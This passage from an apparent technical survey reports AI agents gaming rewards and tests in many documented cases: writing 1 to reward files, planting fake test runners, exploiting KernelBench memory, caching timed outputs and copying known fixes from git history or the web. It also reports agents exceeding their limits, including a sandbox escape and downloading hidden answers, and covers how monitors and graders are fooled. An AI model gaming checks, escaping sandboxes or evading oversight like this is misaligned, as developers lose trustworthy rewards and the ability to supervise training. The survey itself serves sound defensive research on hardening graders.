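A further safeguard is to make the reward reproducible. In *Signed RL Environments* (2026), the grader runs in its own container without network access and reads signed records of the agent's actions. The reward is a fixed function of these records, so a laboratory can recompute it offline and detect changes to the stored value. If a signature fails or part of the record is missing, the reward is zero.

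Designers also need a rule for rollouts that never receive a score. LEGO-RL gives no weight in training to rollouts that end in an infrastructure failure. This is sensible if the failures are accidents, but an agent that could crash the grader whenever its work was about to fail would escape the negative score. SplitBench is stricter. It counts a crash or timeout in the environment that runs the agent's code as a failed test, and treats an attempt as invalid only when the infrastructure itself breaks down.

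### What separate grading costs

Du and colleagues timed each stage of 3,699 training rollouts in LEGO-RL:

| Stage | Mean (seconds) | Median (seconds) | 99th percentile (seconds) | Share of mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox setup | 21.6 | 7.7 | 275.2 | 2.3% |
| Agent setup | 4.2 | 4.0 | 8.4 | 0.5% |
| Agent execution | 840.5 | 708.4 | 2,801.1 | 91.3% |
| Verification | 35.9 | 4.1 | 928.5 | 3.9% |
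| Other | 20.3 | 8.1 | 965.5 | 2.2% |

LEGO-RL grades the work in the agent's own sandbox, so these figures exclude the time needed to set up the second sandbox that replay requires. If the second took as long to set up as the first, it would add about 22 seconds to the mean total of 920 seconds, or 2.3 percent. That delay is small compared with the benefit of closing off the old workspace.

Slow verifications are a bigger problem than the average one. Half finished in about four seconds, but one in a hundred took more than 15 minutes, and a second sandbox adds another stage that can stall. To limit the delays, Du and colleagues give each stage its own time limit and start new rollouts without waiting for the slowest one. In their tests, the median startup time for a sandbox was about 1 second from a ready-made image and 36 seconds when the system had to build the environment first. Replay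 can use the image that the agent's sandbox started from, so it normally has the faster startup.

### Work that replay cannot carry across

Replay assumes that the agent's work consists of files. Harbor's separate grading has the same limit because the grader receives the copied files but not running processes, and the task instructions must require the agent to save everything the grader will need. If the task is to set up a working web server, the running server isn't copied to the grader.

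Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks from two benchmarks to SplitBench and succeeded with 180. They excluded 14 because of SplitBench's design. Five needed special privileges or changes to system folders, four set a speed target, three asked for a running process, and two had results that no reasonable list of folders would cover. All 14 came from Terminal-Bench, where they made up about 16 percent of the tasks. The other benchmark, DeepSWE, consists of 113 changes to software repositories and had no tasks excluded for this reason.

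Converting a task that involves a running service to a file-based format can also go wrong unnoticed. One converted task asks the agent to set up a package server. The conversion passed review, but the grader never checked the server, and an agent that Houlamy and colleagues had told to cheat passed without doing the task. A better conversion might ask for a script that starts the server and have the grader run it in a new sandbox, though this changes the task slightly.

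*Train What You Deploy* (2026), on training a production coding agent, describes a system that moves the grader outside the agent's sandbox for only some tasks. For repository tasks, the system replays patches in a new sandbox. For terminal tasks, it waits until the agent has exited, then places the checker in the agent's own sandbox, runs it and deletes it. The paper argues that an agent can't train against a grader it can't observe. Waiting until the agent exits protects the checker's code, but the checker still runs among programs and settings that the agent may have changed. The agent also learns something about the grader from every reward, even if it never sees the code.

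Long-lived workspaces make the conflict worse. When an agent manages a company's data for weeks, its work is the databases, scheduled jobs and configuration it builds up. Restarting from the original image would erase them, and copying everything would also copy any tampering. Harbor allows a separate grading sandbox for each step of a multi-step task, which allows intermediate checks on selected files. This helps with a report that the agent writes every week, but it isn't enough to test whether the whole system still works.

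Some components have to serve both sides of the boundary or many rollouts at once, including package servers, network proxies, the connection to the language model and the store of sandbox images. A list of permitted destinations does not control what an agent does once it reaches one. Before the July 2026 incident, agents at OpenAI had used a shared package server to pass notes between runs that were supposed to be separate. Prime Intellect's *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* describes how, in August 2026, an agent in a controlled experiment reached the internet from a sandbox that was meant to be offline. Developers have since patched that gap. Designers can limit such problems by giving each rollout its own credentials and storage, and by filtering individual requests as well as destinations. But to filter requests, the proxy has to read encrypted traffic, which enlarges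 the part of the system that must be trusted.

### Formal verification and secure hardware

All these arrangements depend on software that might contain mistakes. Formal verification, which Amodei and colleagues recommended in 2016, means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. For a reward system, a useful specification would be that the recorded reward always equals the grader's output for the patch the agent submitted. The small programs that transfer the patch, start the sandbox and store the score are the natural candidates for a proof. Their guarantee would also depend on the kernel beneath them. In 2009, researchers proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, implements its specification. But a proof covers only what the specification mentions, so it would not rule out a shared package server as a route out of the sandbox if nobody had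 listed it.

Secure hardware can also help protect the grader from a compromised host machine. Some processors can run a program in encrypted memory that the machine's operating system cannot read. They can also issue a signed statement identifying the program they loaded, which is called remote attestation. A training system could then accept only scores that came from the approved grader on such a processor. An agent that escaped its container and took over the host could still stop the grading, but forging a score would be much harder. Attestation would not verify that the tests were good or that the grader received genuine input.

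The systems in this section mostly rely on more ordinary means. SplitBench runs on Docker, a standard container system, and LEGO-RL runs on Docker or Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. Houlamy and colleagues assume that the containers stay secure, and they describe their own evidence as "empirical and bounded". The signed records in *Signed RL Environments* provide part of what attestation would, since they reveal later changes to the evidence, but they can't reveal that a record was already false when the system signed it.

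## Running the agent's own code during grading

Moving the grader to a new sandbox keeps the agent's leftover processes and altered tools away from the tests, but the tests still have to run the agent's code. In the date task, a typical hidden test is a few lines of Python that import the library, use it to parse 29 February 2028 and check the result. Importing a Python file executes it, so the agent's code runs in the same process as the test, with the same permissions. It can read the expected answer, replace the function that compares the answers, end the run early with an exit code of zero, or write a 1 to reward.txt.

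The agent has stopped by the time grading starts, so it has to write the attack into its patch in advance. This is harder than editing the tests directly, but current models can do it. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a model that could read the grader's code attacked a task from the astronomy library Astropy, whose tests already ran in a fresh container. Its submission replaced a comparison function that the tests used from NumPy, a numerical library, with one that did nothing. A second model then gave the tests their own comparison function. The next submission searched the chain of running functions, found the new comparison function and overwrote it.

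### Speed tests in 2025

Several early public cases involved tasks that reward speed, where the grader has to measure the agent's code as it runs. In June 2025, METR reported that frontier models altered the timing of their runs or found the reference answers instead of doing the work. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 model hacked its reward in 30.4 percent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, the most hackable task is making a fine-tuning script run faster.

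The best-known case concerns GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. In February 2025, Sakana AI presented a system that used language models to rewrite operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, as faster kernels in Nvidia's CUDA framework. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x among those and speedups of 50x or more for a few operations.

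Outside users could not confirm the larger claims. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. The company then admitted that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, according to a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

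The tasks came from KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark, and the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a memory exploit of this general type. The grader runs the reference solution, which leaves its answer in the GPU's memory. If the grader then reads the submission's output from the same place, a kernel that computes nothing appears correct and runs very fast.

Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a newer system on 200 KernelBench tasks in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025). The average speedup was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 once they removed flawed tasks. The flaws allowed gaming without any tampering. One task applied softmax, which scales a list of numbers so they add up to 1, to lists with a single entry. The answer was always 1, so a kernel with that value written into it ran 124 times as fast as the reference.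 Another task, multiplication by a diagonal matrix, had a needlessly slow reference. The February report had listed that operation among its largest speedups.

Lange, Sun and colleagues built a new test harness that runs each kernel with several inputs and starting states and estimates its running time in more than one way. The Stanford lab enlarged KernelBench tasks that had finished in microseconds, because the fixed time needed to start a kernel had made up most of the measurement. It also published a check that compares a kernel's measured time with the shortest time the hardware allows. For example, multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and Nvidia's H100 processor can perform at most about 990 trillion a second at the relevant precision, so a kernel timed at less than 0.138 milliseconds cannot have done the full multiplication. The check catches only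 impossible speeds, so a fake speedup over a slow reference can still pass.

Later researchers treat such results with caution. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its kernels with those in Sakana AI's public archive, excluding any archived kernels that a detector classifies as gaming or as plain PyTorch. *Kevin* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write kernels, and added strict rule-based checks because the model could trick the harness or copy the reference.

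### Attacks on Multi-step SWE

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, looked for such faults before releasing their benchmark. The benchmark has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase, such as upgrading an interpreter for the Lua programming language from version 5.1 to 5.5. After each request, a grader in a separate container receives a copy of the workspace, then builds and runs the agent's code.

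Zeng and colleagues treat that code as potentially hostile. During development they attacked the graders with submissions designed to earn reward without doing the work. Each success led to a new check, which they tested against the attack and against the reference solutions. They published six examples:

| Task | Attack | Result before the fix | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-sharing (SMB) server | A background process writes a reward of 1 to the reward file | Step passed | Send the score through a channel the agent cannot write to |
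| Arquillian, a Java project | A planted test runner reports every test as passing | Step passed | Make Java find the grader's own test runner first |
| Go toolchain | A program reads the expected outputs from disk | 62 of 133 cases passed | Run the submission without privileges, and let only root read the outputs |
| Protocol Buffers compiler | The submission unpacks the official compiler during the build and runs it | Step passed | Scan every file the agent can write, including inside compressed files |
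| CityVoice, a web application | A configuration setting turns off warnings about outdated code | Warning check passed | Capture the warnings inside the running process |
| BoringSSL, a cryptography library | A cache returns stored outputs for repeated inputs | 194-fold speedup on one function (reference solution: 38-fold) | Change the inputs slightly on every timed call |

### Rules for grading untrusted code

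The grader should compile the program from the agent's source files and ignore any compiled program already in the workspace, which might not match the source. Building also executes instructions that the agent wrote, so the build needs the same restrictions as the tests. The Protocol Buffers attack happened during the build. Scanning for the official compiler stops that attack but might miss an encrypted copy, so the graders in Multi-step SWE also check for programs that use another process to do their work.

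Submissions should run under an account that can neither write the reward nor read the expected outputs. Without this restriction, the program in the Go task passed 47 percent of the cases by opening the files that contained the expected outputs. This attack alone would have earned no reward in Multi-step SWE, which requires every check to pass, but it would have earned some from a grader that gives partial credit. Restricting the account does not stop background processes, so the graders also end the agent's processes before computing the reward.

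File permissions do not protect memory that the tests share with the submission. In the Arquillian attack, the planted class had the same name as the standard Java test runner, and Java uses the first class of that name it finds. Changing the search order fixes this, but Java tests normally run in the same process as the code they test, so other attacks on the runner, like those on the Astropy tests, may remain. Keeping the expected outputs and the comparison in another process is safer. For the date task, the grader would send a date to a process that runs the library and receive the answer as text. The grader would then do the comparison itself, so the agent's code could affect only its own answer.

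Multi-step SWE tests programs through external interfaces such as the command line or a network protocol, which makes this separation fairly easy. Ordinary repository tests call functions directly, so designers would have to rewrite them and add a small program to pass the inputs along. The CityVoice fix instead collects warnings inside the application's process. A configuration setting can no longer hide them, but code in the same process might still be able to interfere with the collection.

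The grader should also generate its inputs at grading time and vary them. A single call to an encryption function is too short to time accurately, so a timing program repeats it many times. If the input stays the same, the function can compute the answer once and then return a stored copy, as the BoringSSL cache did. Zeng and colleagues now change the input on every timed call and use different inputs for the correctness and speed tests. They also modify published test suites, for example by changing account balances in tests for the Ethereum blockchain, so that memorising the published answers doesn't help an agent on the altered cases.

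Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of the program-improving system AlphaEvolve, recommends running a function twice on the same input to catch random results. This works as a correctness test, but if a timing test repeats inputs, code can seem faster by caching its earlier results. A grader for fast code may therefore need repeated inputs to check correctness and fresh ones to measure speed.

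A missing or incomplete test run should count as a failure. In Multi-step SWE, a step gets zero if the build fails, if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares, or if grading exceeds its time limit. With this rule, the date library could no longer pass by exiting early with a success code. But the grader has to count the completed tests itself, because a planted test runner can report any number.

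Finally, the clock should run outside the submission's process. KernelBench measured time with an ordinary Python function, which submitted code could replace with one that always returned zero, making the speedup infinite. Zhong and colleagues describe a subtler attack on the formula itself:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{\text{running time of the reference}}{\text{running time of the submission}}$$

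The submitted code searched the process's memory for the reference solution and made it do useless calculations before each timed call. The reported speedup was 93,862. Protecting the clock alone would not have helped, because the reference did take longer, so the reference and the submission also need separate processes. On a GPU, the grader must also wait for all the submitted work to finish, because a program can start work on the GPU and continue without waiting for the result.

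*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* measured the combined effect of separate grading and an outside clock on 53 KernelBench tasks. Together, they cut the success rate of attacks by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 93.1 to 3.1 percent when it had no hints, but only from 98.1 to 92.5 percent when it could read the grader's code.

### What adversarial hardening proves

Adversarial hardening means attacking a grader and repairing it after each successful attack. Zhong and colleagues automated this with three language-model agents. A hacker tries to pass without doing the task, and a fixer changes the grader to block any attack that succeeds. A solver then attempts the task honestly to check that the new grader still accepts real solutions. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails three times in one round or the budget runs out. The hacker can read the grader's code,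 which helps a weaker model find faults that a stronger one might find without seeing the code.

One of their experiments shows why the solver is necessary. For KernelBench, they replaced it with a fixed reference solution that never used PyTorch's standard function for loading custom GPU code, so the solution still passed when the fixer blocked that function along with the attacks. In round 11 the fixer tested the function on its own initiative, found that it failed and narrowed the block, but the broader block was copied back from other tasks in later rounds. The final grader stopped every attack in the evaluation but also rejected every honest attempt, so a grader can't be judged by its attack success rate alone. A further repair raised the pass rate for honest attempts to between 92 and 98 percent, depending on the model, and the attacks still failed. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench,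 where a model did act as solver, hardening still reduced the honest pass rate from 76 to 65 percent.

Known attacks on KernelBench fell from 62 percent success to zero, but on Terminal Bench only from 50 to 39 percent. The October 2026 system in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* did better on a different selection of 102 Terminal Bench tasks by first moving the grader to its own sandbox. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, did the hardening, and Claude Opus 5 then attacked the results. The figures are percentages of attempts:

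| Grader | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks without hints | Known attacks | Attacks with access to the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, in the agent's sandbox | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Separate sandbox | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| After 5 rounds of hardening | 91.8 | 13.1 | 7.2 | 72.9 |
| After 15 rounds of hardening | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

Separation provided most of the protection against known attacks. When the same system hardened the graders without separating them, these attacks still succeeded in 82 percent of attempts. Repeated repair mattered more when the attacker could read the code. After a single repair based on up to 15 collected attacks, that attacker still succeeded in at least 72.5 percent of attempts, because the repair could not address faults that appeared only afterward. The gains from repeated repair also slowed, with the last ten rounds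 achieving less than half the gain of the first five.

Such results show that particular attacks, or attacks by a particular model, now fail more often, but another attacker might still find exploits that work. Zhong and colleagues state that their process can defend only against exploits that its hackers discover. In their KernelBench run, the success rate on the list of known attacks reached zero in round 8, yet the hacker was still finding new exploits when the run stopped after 14 rounds.

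Small tests can also miss attacks that rarely succeed. In the same experiment, all 49 attacks without hints failed against the final KernelBench grader. If each attack had a one in a thousand chance of success, all 49 would still fail about 95 percent of the time. Training involves far more attempts, so such an attack would probably succeed at some point.

Zhong and colleagues argue that this is less worrying when the hacker and the agent in training come from the same generation of models, since the two should tend to find the same attacks. This is plausible at the start of training, but training rewards the attacks the hacker missed, so the agent may become better at finding them while the hacker stays the same. Zhong and colleagues suggest updating the hacker periodically. The October paper proposes continuing to harden graders as the agent improves, but leaves experiments on this for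 future work.

Some faults cannot be fixed by changing the grader's code. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Inside a container, no test of the final state can distinguish this from an ordinary deletion. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need a different evaluation infrastructure.

The benchmark developers are also cautious. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that some of their graders may still miss a fault or reject correct work. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that new exploits appear after each repair, often harder to detect, and recommends inspecting any output with a high score. The inspector has to determine whether the code did the required work, because a high score alone doesn't show this. The hardened graders in Multi-step SWE, for example, recorded speedups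 of up to 215 on outputs that passed the correctness checks.

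## Keeping answers and tests out of the agent's sight

A grader has integrity if the agent cannot change how it computes the reward, and secrecy if the agent cannot read the information the grader uses, such as the hidden tests or the human-written fix. The defences described so far mostly provide integrity.

Suppose the date task has perfect integrity. The tests run in a new sandbox, and the agent cannot alter them or the score. But the repository still contains a later commit (a saved version of the code, with a message describing the change) in which a programmer fixed the leap-year bug. The agent searches the history for "29 February", finds the commit and copies its three changed lines. Every test passes, and the grader correctly writes a 1. Training then makes the agent more likely to search the history, although it has learned nothing about dates.

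Capable agents often look up known answers when they can. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a report from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real repositories. By the model's count, 63 percent of the successful attempts retrieved the known fix, mostly from the web. When Jain sealed the repositories' history and restricted internet access, the success rate fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. Retrieved fixes had contributed about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14. This suggests that the agent could have solved most of those tasks itself, but it had no reason to because copying earns the same reward.

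The size of the effect is uncertain. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing later commits alone lowered the older Opus 4.6's score on the same benchmark by 6.9 points, whereas Jain found that the model's score fell by less than one point when web access was also restricted. The prompts may explain some of the difference, because Jain found that agents cheated more when told to keep working without stopping.

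### LEGO-RL's failures and defences

Du and colleagues list six ways in which the reward went wrong while they were developing LEGO-RL:

| Failure | Rate before defences | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the repository's history | 4.6–20.5% | Collapse the history to one commit, and restore it for grading |
| Agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | Use a firewall with different rules for each phase |
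| Agent edits test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading, and undo edits to test files |
| Grader applies the reference fix | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |
| Grader needs network access | Not measured | Package everything that grading needs in advance |
| Repository build is incomplete | Not measured | Report a setup failure instead of a reward of zero |

The 2.5 percent is a share of the tasks that Du and colleagues inspected. The other percentages are probably shares of rollouts, since they count things an agent does during a rollout, but the table doesn't give their denominator or explain what the ranges cover. They are not rates of successful cheating, because an agent may read the history for ordinary reasons, and editing a test file has no effect if the grader replaces the file. The table also doesn't include rates measured after the defences were added, so it can't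 show how well the defences work.

Before the agent starts, LEGO-RL replaces the repository's commit history with a single commit containing the current files. It restores the full history for grading. *One to More, More to One* notes that some projects need the full history because their build reads the version number from its tags.

The system in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a paper on training a language model, keeps the git history up to the task's starting commit and removes everything later. The agent can then look up why someone wrote a line, as a human programmer would, but the cleaning is harder to get right. For instance, deleting a branch leaves its commits in git's storage until a separate cleanup removes them. The MiMo developers had a dedicated agent attack the prepared tasks, and repaired the tasks until it found no more exploits. *Avalon-M1* reports that 519 of 2,698 tasks in a public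 MiMo coding environment still had the solution on the main branch, though the attacking agent may have checked a different version.

The answer may also be outside the history. In *Maco-RL* (2026), one agent copied the missing code from a folder of build output, and another recovered it from a parallel source directory. The developers removed both kinds of copy, along with installed versions of the target project. An installed program can also reveal that a fix exists. In Jain's study, one agent tried to reproduce a bug with a copy of the program that already contained the fix. When the bug didn't appear, the agent inferred that someone had solved the problem and searched for the solution.

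Restoring the history for grading gives the agent another way to cheat, because the agent's code runs during grading. A patch could include a command that looks up the fix in the restored history and applies it before the tests run. The system also restores network access for grading, according to Lego-X, the account that publishes the trained LEGO-RL models. Restoring only the version labels that the build needs would be safer.

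**Network.** Setting up a task often requires downloads that the agent doesn't need, so the firewall has separate rules for each phase, and the agent can't change them. Cleaning a repository's history achieves little if the agent can still download the answer. After the *Avalon-M1* developers cleaned the history of one set of tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

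The developers' later system switches to stricter firewall rules before the agent's first command and closes every connection opened under the old ones. Package services can also supply the fix, so blocking GitHub is not enough. For example, the public Go package service will deliver any later commit of a public repository, so the firewall has to block the task's own project there while allowing the rest of the service.

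LEGO-RL keeps the hidden tests, the reference fix and the list of expected results outside the agent's sandbox until the agent has finished. It then uploads them to that sandbox, where a process the agent left running could read the fix and apply it before the tests start.

Feedback during the rollout can also reveal the tests. In *Avalon-M1*, 60 environments leaked some form of the reference, most often through feedback, attached data or error messages. In one set of tasks, the agent received the names and results of the hidden tests after each failed submission. If the date task did this, the agent would see a name such as "test_1900_is_not_leap" and know which case to add. The environments now return only correctness, scores and counts.

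Sealing the environment does not stop agents from looking for answers. In *Coding or Cheating?*, most of the models tested searched for an answer even though none was available, mainly on hard tasks. The paper attributes this to earlier training in environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but the experiment used models that were already trained, so it could not test where the behavior came from.

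**Failures without cheating.** In the last three rows of the table, the reward stops depending on the agent's work. If the grader applies the human fix before running the tests, even an empty repair can earn a 1. If every rollout of the task gets that reward, the policy learns nothing from them, and the main harm is wasted computation. The damage is worse when the error rewards some behaviour over others. For example, if the human fix failed to apply wherever the agent had edited the same lines, training would reward agents for leaving the bug alone. A grader that gives a zero because a download failed can cause a similar bias if only some kinds of repair need the download.

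### Hidden tests can check what the instructions never said

Hiding the tests can make honest agents fail, because the tests may require details that the instructions leave out. Programmers write tests for a particular fix, often after a discussion that the agent never sees.

The best-known early evidence that hidden tests can be unfair comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to 12 Python projects. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers reviewed a random sample of 1,699 tasks. They flagged 38.3 percent for underspecified descriptions and 61.1 percent for tests that might reject valid solutions. In one task, a user asked why a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning with exact wording that an agent could hardly have guessed, including the version numbers in which the setting would disappear.

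These percentages probably overstate the problem, because three developers rated each task and OpenAI kept the most severe rating. If each developer independently misjudged 10 percent of sound tasks, 27 percent of those tasks would get at least one bad rating. OpenAI acknowledged that its filter, which removed 68.3 percent of the sample, was probably too strict.

The filter also missed many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 of the 500 tasks in the final benchmark, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark. The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the task description,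 so correct repairs that used another name failed.

An agent that has seen the human fix can pass such a test, so unfair tests reward agents for seeing the answers that secrecy is supposed to hide. Closing the sandbox doesn't help if the agent remembers the answer from earlier training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the name from the project's release notes.

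An agent's memory of its training data is hard to remove, but designers can make it less useful. In *Avalon-M1*, agents betting on past cricket matches won 61.8 percent of their bets, against 57.5 percent for a well-calibrated market, which suggests that they remembered some results. The developers altered the historical storms in a simulation of storm insurance so that agents couldn't recognise the seasons. Tasks written from scratch avoid the problem until someone publishes the solutions.

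### Matching the instructions to the tests

Newer benchmarks still have this problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. Some tasks had tests that were too strict or enforced unstated requirements, while others had tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass.

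The audit's method is a reasonable model for checking other benchmarks. An automated filter compared the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Agents with access to each repository then checked whether nearby code made clear any details that seemed to be missing, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review was cheaper and found many of the problems, but it was more lenient, judging 200 tasks broken where the engineers judged 249 broken.

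Zeng and colleagues made well-defined requests one of the design principles of Multi-step SWE and took measures to keep instructions and graders aligned. Testing through a command line or network protocol also helps because the tests don't depend on the names of internal functions, though the instructions still have to describe the interface. In the date task, they could say that the library must accept every valid date in the Gregorian calendar and raise a particular error for any other. An honest agent would then have all the information it needs without knowing which dates the tests use.

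Training systems can also screen tasks by having an agent attempt them. Du and colleagues ran a reference agent four times on each task and kept only the tasks it solved one to three times. This removes tasks that can't be passed using the instructions alone, along with many that are merely hard. But it keeps a task with an unfair test if the reference agent sometimes remembers the answer.

### Blinding the agent to its reward

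In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed a more ambitious form of secrecy called adversarial blinding. Techniques of this kind train one network to predict some variable from a second network's internal state, and train the second network to make that prediction fail. Amodei and colleagues suggested using such a technique to keep an agent from understanding how its reward is generated, which would make the reward harder to hack. They described the idea as "cross-validation for agents", after the practice of testing a model on data withheld from its training.

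In the strict version, the agent would have no mutual information with the hidden part of its environment, so an observer who knew everything about the agent would learn nothing about that part. Designers can't hide the whole reward process this way, because training adjusts the policy to fit rewards that depend on the grader. A policy with no mutual information with the grader would have learned nothing from it. Designers could at most hide details that shouldn't matter, such as where the score is stored, while letting the agent learn what counts as good work.

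Hidden tests are a practical but weaker form of blinding, because each reward reveals a little about them. LEGO-RL's main training runs each had 126 steps, with 64 tasks per step and eight rollouts per task, which makes about 64,500 rewards. If each reward is 0 or 1, it carries at most one bit, so a whole run reveals at most 8 kilobytes about all the graders combined. Each task came up about three times, so only about 24 rewards depended on its tests, far too few to reconstruct a long test file. But if thousands of graders share a habit, such as never testing error messages, thousands of rewards reflect it, so secrecy protects shared habits much less well than the details of one task.

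Agents also reason explicitly about graders. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, lists "evaluator-aware patching" among the behaviours that can lead to hacking. In this behaviour, the agent considers hidden tests or how grading works when it decides on its final repair. This can be harmless, since an agent that expects a test for the year 1900 may write a better leap-year rule. In one of the paper's examples, however, the agent worked out conditions under which the grading software would skip some tests.

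An agent gains most from knowing a grader's patterns when one answer is usually right. An *Avalon-M1* task asked agents to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs. An interpreter that printed "error" for every input earned 75 percent of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. Agents could have found this answer without reading the hidden tests, by trying it and seeing the score.

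Designers can remove this advantage by changing how they count. For tests that ask whether an input is valid, the *Avalon-M1* developers used a measure called Youden's $J$:

$$J = (\text{share of valid inputs accepted}) + (\text{share of invalid inputs rejected}) - 1$$

If 90 percent of the hidden tests for the date library use invalid dates, a library that rejects every date passes 90 percent of the tests, but its $J$ is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. A library that accepts every date also scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0 on average. The agent therefore gains nothing from knowing the proportion of invalid dates, although it could still exploit a subtler pattern in the tests, such as the absence of dates before 1970.

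## How learned overseers detect cheating and how they fail

A hidden test checks only the cases its author thought of. A person reading the date library's code would notice a line that accepts 29 February 2024 and no other leap day, even if no test covers 2028. Learned overseers automate this kind of reading so that it can be applied to every rollout during training.

### What each kind reads and returns

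A reward model trained on human preferences assigns a number to a response or a short clip of behaviour. Training normally uses that number as the reward.

A language model can instead judge the finished work. It reads the task, the submission and a description of what counts as cheating, and returns a verdict or a score. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) use a judge that gives a whole-number score from 0 to 10. They treat high scores as cheating and set the threshold so that the judge flags about 5 percent of honest responses.

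A third kind of overseer reads the whole rollout. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, gives its judges a record of the files the agent read and wrote, its calls to the evaluator, its final code and recomputed scores. The judges decide whether the agent's improvement is genuine, then classify any cheating by type. The detector in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) returns "pass", "fail" or, if the evidence is insufficient, "not applicable". Its instructions include the rule "Judge what the agent obtained, not where it connected," so an agent may consult a library's manual online before solving the task independently.

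A probe is a small model that reads the agent's activations, the numbers its neural network computes while it writes, and returns a score between 0 and 1. It is trained on activations from honest and dishonest examples. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a probe on two versions of a language model, one fine-tuned on ordinary examples and the other on reward hacks, then tests it on versions fine-tuned on a mixture of the two. Probes need little extra computation because the agent has already computed the activations.

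Designers can subtract a penalty from the reward of a flagged rollout, set the reward to zero, or discard the rollout. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts at the date task, one repairs the library, one cheats its way past the tests and six fail. Subtracting the average reward of the other attempts from each reward, as in the formula for training coding agents given earlier, produces these scores:

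| Treatment of the cheat | Score of the cheat | Score of the honest success | Score of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.86 | −0.29 |
| Reward set to zero | −0.14 | 1 | −0.14 |
| Penalty of 2 | −1.14 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Rollout discarded | None | 1 | −0.17 |

Setting a flagged rollout's reward to zero makes the cheat score the same as a failure, and a penalty makes it score lower. Discarding the rollout teaches the policy nothing about the cheat. If no attempt in the group succeeds honestly, only the penalty discourages cheating, because the other two leave every remaining score at zero. But a penalty also does the most damage when the overseer mistakenly flags honest work.

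### What tests miss

A language model that reads the date library's patch can recognise the special case because the line's only purpose is to satisfy one input. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that when detectors identified a hack correctly, they usually quoted specific code, such as the hard-coded values.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di et al., 2026) describes two cheats that earned full reward even though the graders were isolated. In one, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and its submission switched off the check that makes such proofs trustworthy. In the other, the agent had to work out which telecom records belonged together, but it downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Another agent earned the same reward on that task by doing the work, so only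 an overseer that knew what the downloaded files were could tell the two apart.

The overseer therefore needs more than the transcript of a rollout, which does not show which files the grader received or where the final reward came from. Zheng and colleagues report that a detector given only the transcript was right 36 percent of the time, while BenchShield, which also uses records from the host machine, was right 96 percent of the time. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the added records may not explain the whole gap.

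An overseer must also distinguish cheating from ordinary mistakes, since both can produce a higher score than the work deserves. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) tested this with a small agent that matched orders to delivery records. The agent could inflate its score by removing unresolved orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. It tried to do so in 14 of 60 rollouts, and another 35 were honest failures.

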